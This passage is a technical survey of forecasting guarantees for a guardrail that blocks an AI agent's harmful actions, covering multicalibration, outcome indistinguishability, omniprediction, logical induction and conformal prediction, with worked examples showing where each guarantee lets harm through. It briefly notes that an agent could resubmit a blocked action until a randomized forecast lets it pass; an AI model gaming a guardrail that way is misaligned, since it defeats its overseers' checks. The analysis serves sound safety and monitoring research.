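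Adding more randomly chosen groups wouldn't help protect particular kinds of case. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) points out that a constant forecast stays approximately multicalibrated even on a very large number of such groups. Each random group has nearly the same average outcome as the whole population.

A group can be useful without matching the dangerous cases exactly. If a fraction $u$ of a group's cases are unusual, its harm rate is $0.01 + 0.49u$, which exceeds the guardrail's threshold of 0.05 once $u$ is above about 8%, only modestly higher than the 5% in the whole stream. But a crude group makes the guardrail too cautious. In a stream of 10,000 actions, a group with all 500 unusual actions and 4,500 ordinary ones has a harm rate of 0.059, so the guardrail would block half of all actions. Adding a narrower group inside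 it would let the algorithm release most of those ordinary actions.

No collection of groups can make up for missing information. If nothing in the records distinguishes unusual actions from ordinary ones, no function of the context can pick them out. "The actions that turned out to be harmful" can't serve as a group either, because nobody can tell which actions belong to it when the forecast is due.

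### Finding a violated group

A designer who doesn't know which distinctions matter can use a very large collection of groups. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four features. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 18 here. But checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which is infeasible for richer collections, such as all groups that a short program can identify.

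The alternative is to learn which group the predictor is miscalibrated on. An algorithm can label each case with its miss, $y - p(x)$, and look for a rule that predicts these labels. Computer scientists call a version of this task weak agnostic learning. If some rule in a class correlates with the labels, the learner must find a rule that correlates with them at least slightly. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to be correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient method for weak agnostic learning gives an efficient method for multicalibration, and vice versa.

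Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some collections for which any multicalibration algorithm's running time must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups, which is a problem for the richest collections. This is because a short program with a secret key can pick out a set of cases that looks random to anyone without the key, so a dangerous kind of action can be simple to describe but infeasible to find.

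Checking someone else's predictor can be harder still. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) assumes a fast routine that finds the group best correlated with any given set of labels. With this routine, a developer can efficiently learn a multicalibrated predictor. Yet for some collections of groups, estimating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to exist. Within a group, the forecasts may be too high at some values and too low at others, and the known method tries every combination of too high and too low across the forecast values. With 20 values, that takes about a million runs of the routine.

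A regulator could ask for a stronger property, *swap multicalibration*, which allows a different worst group for each forecast value. The regulator can then check each value separately, which takes only 40 runs for 20 values. A small swap error guarantees a small multicalibration error, so this is a practical test, though developers need more data to pass it.

### Do the groups bring realizability back?

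Choosing the groups is partly like choosing a Bayesian prior, because both require somebody to decide in advance which distinctions could matter. If none of a Bayesian's theories distinguishes ordinary from unusual actions, the Bayesian cannot learn the difference from any amount of data. The correction algorithm cannot learn it either if none of its groups separates the two. Gopalan and Hu note that the available data and computing power limit the choice of groups.

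Multicalibrated forecasts must equal the true probabilities if the collection of groups is rich enough. As *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) observes, making every possible context its own group would be enough, but this requires data on every context. Globus-Harris and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for collections of real-valued functions. In any set of cases where the true probability varies, some function in the collection must predict the outcomes better than the best constant does.

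Like realizability, this is an assumption about the world that nobody can fully verify from data. But it is much weaker, because no function in the collection has to be true or even close. Each only has to predict slightly better than a constant on some of the cases, and the algorithm combines them.

A poor choice of groups makes the multicalibration guarantee weak but not false, whereas the Bayesian upper limit on harm can be wrong when every theory is false, as it was for the unusual actions. If the groups are only days of the week, for example, then on every day of the week, 3.45% of the actions with a forecast of 0.0345 do harm. Anyone can read the list of groups to see what the guarantee covers.

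That reply successfully defends the guarantee, but it is less help to someone who relies on the guardrail, which allows every unusual action in both cases. The practical advantage of a multicalibrated predictor is that it is easier to fix. Someone only has to notice that unusual actions might be different and add them as a group, whereas fixing the Bayesian predictor requires a complete theory of how the data arise that fits well enough to gain posterior weight. However, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* warns that adding groups doesn't always reduce squared error, and argues for groups likely to carry useful signal, such as those based on features of a language model's written reasoning.

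### What multicalibration costs

Ordinary calibration takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ past cases to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$, because always forecasting the estimated overall rate is enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For an error of 0.01, that means about a million cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The original 2017 algorithm needed about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ by the same measure.

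The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from collections of groups that prevent errors in different contexts from averaging out. The proof uses about $1/\varepsilon$ contexts, whose true probabilities rise in steps, and a small number of groups designed so that any predictor multicalibrated on them must be close to the true probability in nearly every context. Each context takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases to learn. With a fixed number of groups, the extra factor disappears because one can estimate the rate separately for each combination of group memberships. There are up to $2^k$ combinations for $k$ groups, so this works only when $k$ is small.

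Until recently, only randomized predictors, which can give the same case different forecasts on different occasions, reached the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate. This would be a serious flaw in a guardrail, because an agent could resubmit a blocked action until it got a forecast that let it through. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, June 2026) showed that deterministic predictors can reach the same rate. The best earlier rate for deterministic predictors was about $\varepsilon^{-6}$, or a trillion cases for an error of 0.01.

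Noarov and Roth use two equally common contexts to explain why removing a predictor's randomness can break its calibration. One context is always followed by outcome 0 and the other always by outcome 1. A randomized predictor forecasts 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise in the first context, and does the reverse in the second. It is perfectly calibrated, but if one of the two forecasts is fixed for each context, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Fixing the random choices adds little error when every context is rare, because the resulting errors tend to cancel. When a context is common, the data already give a fairly good estimate of its true rate. Noarov and Roth therefore compute a range for the rate in each context, which is narrow for common contexts and wide for rare ones. They restrict the random forecasts to values near that range before fixing them.

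Against an adaptive adversary, known algorithms keep the total multicalibration error over $T$ rounds to order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, even with very many groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved in January 2026 that no algorithm can do better in general. The three groups described earlier, for forecasts that are too high, too low or close to the true probability, are enough to force this rate. Forecasts that are often far from the true probability produce a large error on these groups, so the forecaster has to stay close to it most of the time. The true probability takes about $T^{1/3}$ different values, and the chance errors at those values add up to order $T^{2/3}$, as in Hart's proof.

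The groups in this proof depend on the forecast, so the forecaster can't know which group a round belongs to before choosing. With a fixed number of groups that depend only on the context, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of memberships, and the rate is the same as for ordinary calibration. About $(\log T)^3$ such groups are enough to make the rate $T^{2/3}$ again, up to logarithmic factors. This is only slightly worse than the best known bound for ordinary calibration, which has an exponent just below 2/3.

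How well these error levels protect the guardrail depends on how rare the dangerous cases are. Any unusual action that the guardrail allows has a forecast of at most 0.05, which is too low by at least 0.45. If unusual actions form a group and the multicalibration error is $\varepsilon$, the wrongly allowed actions make up at most $\varepsilon/0.45$ of all cases. For an error of 0.01, this is 2.2% of all cases, or up to 44% of the unusual ones. To guarantee that the guardrail catches 95% of unusual actions, the error has to be about 0.001. This takes around a billion past cases at the general $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate, or a million if there are only a few groups.

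### What happens when the mix of cases changes?

A predictor usually meets a different mix of cases in use than in its training data. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that multiaccuracy can protect against this without anyone knowing the new mix in advance. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times more common context $x$ is in the new population than in the old one. If the probability of each outcome given the context hasn't changed, then

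$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[y - p(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,(y - p(x))\big]$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the multiaccuracy condition, with $w$ in place of a group. If the collection includes $w$, the average forecast in the new population will be nearly right.

For example, suppose the share of unusual actions rises from 5% to 50%. Unusual actions become 10 times more common and ordinary ones about half as common. Two groups, all cases and unusual cases, are enough to build this $w$. A predictor that is accurate on both groups will correctly forecast an average harm rate of 0.255 in the new population, while a constant forecast of 0.0345 is too low by a factor of about seven. An error of 0.001 on each group in the old population could grow to as much as 0.01 in the new one.

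Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys, using data from the first to estimate what share of people in the second had died within 15 years. The death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. A standard machine-learning model's estimate for the second survey was off by 1.1 percentage points, and the same model after correction was off by 0.5. A common method that reweights the first survey's data to match the second's population was off by 2.4. The correction also reduced the error in every age, sex and ethnic group they list except people aged 75 and over, for whom it rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

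The result depends on the collection containing something close to $w$. Kim and colleagues prove that the extra error grows with the distance between $w$ and its best approximation in the collection. In a second experiment, on voting rates, they artificially exaggerated the differences between two samples. A model corrected with decision trees did well when the shift followed a decision tree, but had considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth logistic formula. *HappyMap* (2023) calls the case where the collection contains $w$ "realizable". This is still a realizability assumption, but it concerns how the population might change instead of how harm arises. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) studies when multicalibration itself, and not just the accuracy of the overall average, carries over to the new population.

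No choice of groups helps if the outcomes change. If ordinary actions became harmful 20% of the time, the predictor would still give them a 1% chance of harm, and the guardrail would keep allowing them until someone collected new data. The method also doesn't cover a kind of action that never appeared in the old data, because no finite weight can make zero cases represent it.

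## When can a predictor's world not be told from the real one?

A multicalibrated predictor has to match the recorded outcomes within every specified group. A more general requirement is that its forecasts could have produced those outcomes. Suppose we replace the real outcomes of past cases with outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. If nobody can tell the resulting record from the real one, nobody has evidence against the forecasts.

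### Real and simulated outcomes

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a definition. It starts from an old puzzle about what a forecast for one person means. We can observe whether a patient survives for five years, but not the true probability that they would, and the process may not even involve chance. The definition therefore compares outcomes.

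Take a case with context $x$, forecast $p(x)$ and real outcome $y$. Its simulated outcome $\tilde y$ comes from tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p(x)$. A distinguisher $A$ receives the case with one of the two outcomes and returns 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every distinguisher in a chosen class,

$$\Big|\,\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\,\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

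If a distinguisher returns 1 on only 3% of real cases, it must also return 1 on close to 3% of simulated cases. Returning 1 does not mean a pass, unlike in the tests that Alice set for Bob.

The table applies two distinguishers to the two-context example. One depends only on whether harm occurred, and the other also depends on whether the action was unusual.

| Distinguisher returns 1 if | Real outcomes | Simulated, all forecasts 0.0345 | Simulated, all forecasts 0.01 | Simulated, true probabilities |
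|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action did harm | 3.45% | 3.45% | 1% | 3.45% |
| The action was unusual and did harm | 2.5% | 0.17% | 0.05% | 2.5% |

Both distinguishers can tell the real world from that of the settled Bayesian, which forecasts 0.01 for everything. Only the distinguisher that sees the context can do so for the constant forecast of 0.0345. Gopalan and Hu show that perfect calibration is equivalent to indistinguishability when the distinguishers see only the forecast and the outcome.

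A gap of about 2.3 percentage points in a single case becomes easier to detect over many cases. Over 1,000 cases, there would be about 25 harmful unusual actions in reality and about two in the simulation. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap a distinguisher can achieve with $m$ cases is at most $m$ times the largest single-case gap, under conditions that let a single-case distinguisher imitate the longer record. The proof replaces real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time, and each replacement can change the result by no more than the single-case gap. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 could therefore be easy to detect in a record of several thousand cases.

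### What a distinguisher can see

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of survival.

| Level | What the board sees besides a patient's file and outcome | Closely related condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The forecast for that patient | Multicalibration |
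| Oracle access | Forecasts for any other patients, real or invented | None |
| Code access | The program itself | None |

The links to multiaccuracy and multicalibration follow from a line of algebra. Because an outcome is either 0 or 1, the distinguisher's answer equals $A(x,0)$ plus $y$ times the difference $A(x,1)-A(x,0)$. Simulated outcomes average $p(x)$, so the gap between the two worlds is

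$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_A(x)\,(y-p(x))\big]\Big|,\qquad g_A(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0)$$

This is the multiaccuracy condition with $g_A$ in place of a group. If the distinguisher also receives the forecast, $g_A$ can depend on it, and the condition becomes a form of multicalibration.

One predictor in the previous section gave half of the unusual actions a forecast of 0 and the other half a forecast of 1. Its average for unusual actions was right, so a distinguisher that checks only for harm among unusual actions finds no difference between the real cases and the simulation. A distinguisher with access to the forecasts can check for harmful unusual actions with a forecast of 0, which make up 1.25% of real cases and never appear in the simulation.

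### Why oracle and code access are harder

For any class of distinguishers, some predictor satisfies each of the four levels, however complicated the real process is, but the predictor's size varies greatly. The construction works like the multicalibration algorithm, with distinguishers in place of groups, and makes at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections.

With sample access, each correction adds about as much computation as one distinguisher uses. With oracle access, a distinguisher can query $q$ other forecasts, so each new version of the predictor must contain $q$ copies of the previous version. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a $q$ of 10, ignoring constants, the predictor is about 100 times as large as a distinguisher under sample access and $10^{100}$ times as large under oracle access. The bound for code access is even larger, with an exponential in the exponent.

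A cleverer construction probably can't avoid this growth. The argument uses cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another, such as people who all know each other. Computer scientists believe that the time needed to count cliques of size $k$ in a large network rises steeply with $k$. But the count for size five is easy to get from counts for size four. It is the number of cliques of four among each person's acquaintances, added up over everyone in the network and divided by five.

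Dwork and colleagues build a set of cases whose outcomes depend on clique counts of increasing size. To check an outcome for size five, a distinguisher asks the predictor about size four and does a little arithmetic. Another distinguisher has already checked the answers for size four, and so on down to a size that is easy to count directly. Every distinguisher is fast, yet a predictor that satisfies them all must be able to solve the hardest problem. (Indistinguishability allows some wrong answers, so the full proof also needs a way to recover a correct count from answers that are only usually right.)

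From this they conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software, such as the tools that US courts use, should be able to run it on cases they choose, not only inspect past forecasts. The extra power comes from choosing questions in light of the case under examination. If auditors ask all their questions beforehand and keep only a short summary of the answers, a suitable class of distinguishers with sample access can do as well. For a guardrail, an auditor might change one detail of a blocked action and see whether the forecast changes.

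### With and without limits on the distinguishers

If the class contains every possible distinguisher, even without access to the forecasts, the predictor has to be close to the truth. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability. One distinguisher returns 1 if harm occurs in a context where the forecast is too low, and its gap is the average amount by which forecasts fall short. Another does the same where they are too high. Each gap is at most $\varepsilon$, so

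$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,p(x)-p^*(x)\,\big|\le 2\varepsilon$$

Nobody could run all these distinguishers, because picking out exactly the contexts with forecasts that are too low requires knowing the true probabilities.

When the class of distinguishers is limited, a wrong model can satisfy all of them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a process in which half of all cases are certain to have outcome 1 and the rest are certain to have outcome 0, but no efficient computation can tell which are which. No efficient observer can then distinguish a constant forecast of 0.5 from the truth, although the forecast is off by 0.5 in every case. They describe such a forecast as the best computationally feasible one.

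The effect on a guardrail depends on what the distinguishers miss. If they can detect unusual actions but can't separate the harmful half from the rest, a forecast of 0.5 for each unusual action passes their tests, and the guardrail blocks all the unusual actions, including every harmful one. If they can't detect unusual actions at all, a forecast of 0.0345 for every action passes, and the guardrail blocks nothing.

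The definition assumes nothing about $p^*$, so it doesn't require realizability, but it depends on what the records contain. If investigators later discover a way to recognize unusual actions, they can add it to the data and continue correcting the existing predictor. Only a limited number of such discoveries can force large changes, but no one can tell from the guarantee when they will happen.

### One predictor for many decisions

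People with different stakes may use the same forecasts. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an infectious disease. The harm from a mistake differs between deciding whether a possibly infected person should go for a walk and deciding whether they should work in a nursing home. A *loss function* specifies how bad each combination of action and outcome is. Developers usually train a model to minimize one loss function, which is awkward when they don't yet know how bad each outcome would be or when users disagree about it.

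An *omnipredictor* serves a whole collection of loss functions at once. Let $k_\ell(p)$ be the action that minimizes expected loss $\ell$ if the forecast $p$ is correct, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a benchmark class of decision rules. For every loss function in the collection, an omnipredictor satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))\big]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,c(x))\big]+\varepsilon$$

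Users who treat the forecasts as true probabilities do almost as well as the best rule in the class, even if that rule is chosen for their particular loss function. This holds without assuming that any model of the data is correct.

The guardrail's threshold reflects one such loss function, which assigns a loss of 1 to blocking a harmless action, 19 to allowing a harmful one, and 0 to correct decisions. Blocking has an expected loss of $1-p$ and allowing has an expected loss of $19p$, so blocking has the lower expected loss if $p$ is above 0.05. A user who considers harm 99 times as bad as an unnecessary block would use a threshold of 0.01 with the same forecasts.

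### Why users can act on the forecasts

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a short explanation. In the simulated world the forecasts *are* the true probabilities, so acting on them is the best anyone can do there. If two kinds of expected loss stay the same between the simulated and real worlds, the advantage carries over:

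$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k_\ell(p))]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,k_\ell(p))]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,c)]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,c)]$$

Calibration is enough to ensure the approximation on the left, which concerns the loss from acting on the forecasts. The one on the right concerns the loss from following a benchmark rule $c$, and it holds if the forecasts are multiaccurate for functions derived from the rules and their losses. For the guardrail, this means the average forecast must be accurate both among the actions a rule would block and among those it would allow.

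The constant forecast of 0.0345 shows how the argument can fail. These are the expected costs per action:

| Rule | Simulated from the constant forecast | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Block everything | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Block only unusual actions | 0.671 | 0.206 |

Blocking unusual actions has a slightly higher loss than allowing everything in the simulated world, but less than a third of the loss in the real one. If the benchmark class contains only "allow everything" and "block everything", the constant forecast qualifies as an omnipredictor and the guardrail lets all the harm through. The forecast no longer qualifies once "block unusual actions" is added to the class.

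With that rule in the class, the guarantee becomes useful. Allowing an unusual action incurs a loss of 9.5 on average and blocking it incurs 0.5, so each wrong decision to allow one adds 9. If the guardrail's average loss per action is within 0.045 of the best rule's, it wrongly allows at most 0.5% of all actions, or 10% of the unusual ones.

### What the decision guarantee requires

*Omnipredictors* proves that multicalibration is enough for all convex loss functions that don't change too abruptly, provided the groups correspond to the benchmark rules. Convexity means that each further step in the wrong direction adds at least as much loss as the one before. The proof also covers weighted sums of the rules, but not cutoffs applied to them. A designer who wants to compete with the rule "block if the risk score exceeds 7" can't rely on multicalibration for the score alone and should include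 the cutoff rule.

The 2022 analysis showed that ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy can replace full multicalibration in important cases. If every benchmark rule only allows or blocks, the two together work for any bounded loss function, convex or not.

This route also needs less data than multicalibration. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that obtaining omnipredictors from multicalibration takes many samples. Noarov and Roth prove that a deterministic omnipredictor needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases times the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. With a million distinguishers and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 140,000 cases, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For the same error, the general rate for multicalibration gives about a million cases before its own logarithmic factors.

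Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026) that good decisions do not require accurate forecasts, even on average. Suppose a lamp is on if exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Each benchmark rule looks at only one switch. Knowing the position of one switch does not help predict whether the lamp is on, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated and therefore an omnipredictor for convex losses.

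Another predictor raises the forecast to 1 whenever the lamp is on and leaves it at 0.5 when the lamp is off. Moving a forecast toward the truth never makes decisions based on it worse, so this predictor is also an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 0.75, while the lamp is on only half the time. Someone who uses an omnipredictor's forecasts to estimate expected harm, and not just to choose actions, could be badly misled.

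A stronger condition, *loss outcome indistinguishability*, rules this out. It requires that switching from a benchmark rule to acting on the forecasts change the loss by nearly the same amount in the real and simulated worlds. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the condition is equivalent in power to multiaccuracy plus a form of calibration suited to the loss functions. Earlier work had shown only that the combination was sufficient.

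The proof uses a neutral action, one whose loss doesn't depend on the outcome. With squared error, for example, a guess of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25. Because the guess has the same loss in both worlds, comparing the forecasts with it isolates the loss from acting on them. That loss must therefore match between the worlds, which gives the calibration part. Comparing the forecasts with any other rule then gives the multiaccuracy part, with at most twice the error.

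As described, the guardrail has no neutral action, because its loss depends on the outcome whether it allows or blocks. But we can subtract 19 from the loss of both decisions whenever an action is harmful. The loss from allowing is then always zero, and the comparison between any two rules stays the same. The resulting form of calibration is quite weak. For these losses, the average forecast has to be right among the actions the guardrail blocks. Treating blocking as the neutral action gives the same requirement for the actions it allows.

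### Outcomes with more than two values

A guardrail might need to predict how much harm an action will do, which is not a yes-or-no outcome. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended outcome indistinguishability to such predictions. But a forecast over $L$ possible outcomes is a list of $L$ probabilities, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with $L$, which soon becomes a problem. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) shows that a predictor whose size grows only polynomially with $L$ can be indistinguishable from the real world to efficient distinguishers with sample access. Multicalibration can require the predictor's size to grow exponentially, as can full calibration combined with multiaccuracy.

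*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) gives an efficient online method for predicting outcomes that are categories, numbers or lists of numbers. It applies defensive forecasting to whole probability distributions, choosing each one so that the gap between predicted and real outcomes will be small for every distinguisher in an infinite class. Over $T$ rounds, the average gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for any sequence of outcomes.

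One example is a language model that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The distinguishers apply weights to a numerical description of the preceding text. If the weights and the description each have length at most one, the average gap after a million tokens is at most 0.004, wherever the text came from. Another example is forecasting daily rainfall in all 50 US states. Here, distinguishers can check both the averages and whether the forecasts capture the tendency for a storm in Massachusetts to reach Rhode Island.

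Farina and Perdomo don't claim that the distributions are close to a true distribution, and the data need not have one. The guarantee is also limited by the information available to the distinguishers. For numerical outcomes, this is only a fixed number of moments, which are averages of the outcome, its square, its cube and so on.

Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1. One forecast gives a 2% chance of a harm of 0.5. Another gives a 0.33% chance of a harm of 1, the worst case, and a 2.67% chance of a harm of 0.25. Both have the same mean and variance, so distinguishers that use only those two moments can't distinguish a forecast that allows for the worst case from one that doesn't. A designer who cares about the worst case would have to include higher moments or predict it as a separate yes-or-no outcome.

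### Logical induction

Calculation alone can settle some questions, such as whether a program will ever delete a certain file when run on a given input. Ordinary probability theory requires a statement to have probability 1 if it follows from the axioms and 0 if its negation does. No computer can work out everything that follows from the axioms, so a real predictor needs probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

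*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities over time. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains the probabilities as share prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders may buy or sell at the current prices, much as Skeptic does in defensive forecasting.

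The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Then, if an efficiently computable pattern determines which statements in a sequence are true, the prices eventually follow the pattern, often long before the algorithm could check the statements. If the truth values look random to every efficient method, the prices approach the frequency of true statements. For example, if no efficient method can predict the very distant digits of pi and a tenth of them are sevens, the price of "this digit is a seven" should approach 10 cents.

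Logical inductors are also calibrated in the limit. If every statement in an efficiently listed sequence can eventually be proved or disproved, and infinitely many of them have prices between 60 and 70 cents, then the share of true statements among those priced in that range settles within it, or at least keeps returning to it.

Logical induction doesn't require anyone to choose groups or distinguishers. Suppose harm in the two-context example depends on what a program does, so proofs eventually settle each case, and a simple calculation identifies the unusual actions. If the price of harm stayed at 3.45 cents for every action, a trader could buy shares only in unusual actions and make about 47 cents on each. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep that price forever, even if nobody has suggested treating unusual actions separately.

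However, the guarantee gives no useful rate. It forbids unlimited profits but allows any finite profit, which is all traders can make in a finite time. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, it would still be a logical inductor. Defensive forecasting limits the error after any given number of rounds, but logical induction offers no such limit for any date. A guardrail that relied on logical induction could therefore allow harmful unusual actions for any finite length of time without violating the guarantee.

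## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does it fail?

Conformal prediction has an error bound even with a handful of past cases, whereas logical induction has none for any finite date. The bound requires an assumption about the data, usually exchangeability. Conformal prediction outputs sets of answers, and statisticians call the rate at which these sets contain the true answer *coverage*. Vovk, one of the inventors of defensive forecasting, published an early version of conformal prediction with Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998.

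### Building a prediction set

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs some past cases that played no part in training the predictor. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a *score* that measures how badly an answer fits the predictor's output. For numerical predictions, the size of the error is a common choice.
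2. Compute the score of the true answer in each of $n$ past cases, called the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the conformal quantile.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the quantile.

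Suppose a program predicts how long bus trips take, and we want sets with 80% coverage. Ten past trips went as follows.

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted minutes | 30 | 42 | 25 | 38 | 50 | 33 | 45 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Actual minutes | 33 | 41 | 32 | 36 | 62 | 37 | 40 | 37 | 36 | 46 |
| Score | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

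Since 0.8 × 11 is 8.8, we need the ninth smallest score, which is 9. If the program predicts 35 minutes for the next trip, the set runs from 26 to 44 minutes. For 90% coverage we would need the tenth smallest score, and the set would run from 23 to 47. For 95% we would need an eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the set has to include every possible time. To avoid this, a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% target at least 99.

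### Why the coverage holds

Under exchangeability, if no two scores are equal, the new trip's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11. The set contains the true time exactly when that rank is 9 or lower, which has a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. In general,

$$P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) = \frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

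The guarantee doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, though a bad predictor makes the sets larger. If the bus program added an hour to every prediction, the ninth smallest score would be 62, and the next set would run from 33 minutes to 157. The coverage would still be 82%, but the set would be almost useless. The guarantee would also hold if the predictor were a Bayesian posterior whose theories are all false.

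The predictor does have to be fixed before anyone uses the calibration cases. Scores from its own training cases would be misleadingly small, because the training has already fitted the predictor to them. (Another version, full conformal prediction, avoids setting cases aside. It retrains the predictor with each possible answer to the new case, which uses the data better but usually takes far more computation.)

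### What the probability averages over

The 82% is an average over random draws of all eleven trips. If we repeated the procedure many times, each time with ten fresh calibration trips and one new trip, the set would contain the true time in 82% of the repetitions. If someone calibrates once and uses the same quantile for years, their sets may contain the true time more or less often than that.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and there are no ties, this long-run coverage follows a known distribution that depends only on the number of calibration cases and the target. With ten trips, the long-run coverage has about a 15% chance of being below 70%. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, it is typically within about one percentage point of 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose a slightly higher target so that a single calibration will probably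 give high enough coverage. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, not just exchangeability.

### How average coverage can hide every harm

In the two-context example, a prediction set can contain "harm", "no harm", both or neither. If every set contains only "no harm", coverage is 96.55%, which exceeds a 90% target. But the sets miss every harm, and their coverage among unusual actions is only 50%.

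Split conformal prediction gives these sets when the predictor is the settled Bayesian, which forecasts a 0.01 probability of harm for every action. An answer's score is one minus its forecast probability, so "no harm" scores 0.01 and "harm" scores 0.99. More than 90% of calibration cases are harmless and score 0.01, so the quantile is 0.01 and the sets never include "harm".

The table shows what happens with other forecasts and targets, given a large calibration set.

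| Forecasts | Target | Set for ordinary actions | Set for unusual actions | Overall coverage | Coverage in unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled Bayesian | 90% | No harm | No harm | 96.55% | 50% |
| Settled Bayesian | 97% | Both | Both | 100% | 100% |
| True probabilities | 90% | No harm | Neither | 94.05% | 0% |
| True probabilities | 95% | No harm | Both | 99.05% | 100% |

Coverage is a poor guide to the quality of a guardrail's decisions. In the third row, which looks the worst, both answers have a score of 0.5 in unusual cases. That is above the quantile, so the set is empty and can't contain the truth. But a guardrail that allows an action only if its set is exactly "no harm" would make every decision correctly with these sets. With the second row's sets, which have perfect coverage, the same guardrail would block every action.

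Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. Suppose a model has memorized 90% of the cases it will be tested on and has learned nothing that applies to the rest. It can reach 90% coverage by being right about every memorized case and wrong about every new one.

### Why no method can promise coverage in every case

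A guardrail would ideally have 90% coverage in each individual context $x$:

$$P(\text{the set contains the true answer} \mid x) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every } x$$

If no context ever occurs twice, no method can guarantee coverage in each context for every possible distribution and still give useful sets. Vovk and, separately, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved early versions of this result, which Barber and others extended. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by comparing two worlds.

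Let $x$ be any context and $y$ any answer, however absurd. The second world is the same as the first, except that one case in a billion has the context $x$ and the answer $y$. In the second world $y$ is always the right answer in context $x$, so the set for $x$ has to include it at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 past cases have only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one of these special cases. The data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the set must include $y$ almost as often in the first world. Since the special cases can be made arbitrarily rare, the set must include $y$ at least 90% of the time in the first world too.

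This holds for every answer in every context. If the answers are unbounded numbers, the sets must have infinite average length. If the answers are "harm" and "no harm", every action's set must include "harm" at least 90% of the time, so the guardrail would block at least 90% of even the safest actions. A method that ignored the data and returned all the answers 90% of the time and none otherwise would also satisfy the requirement.

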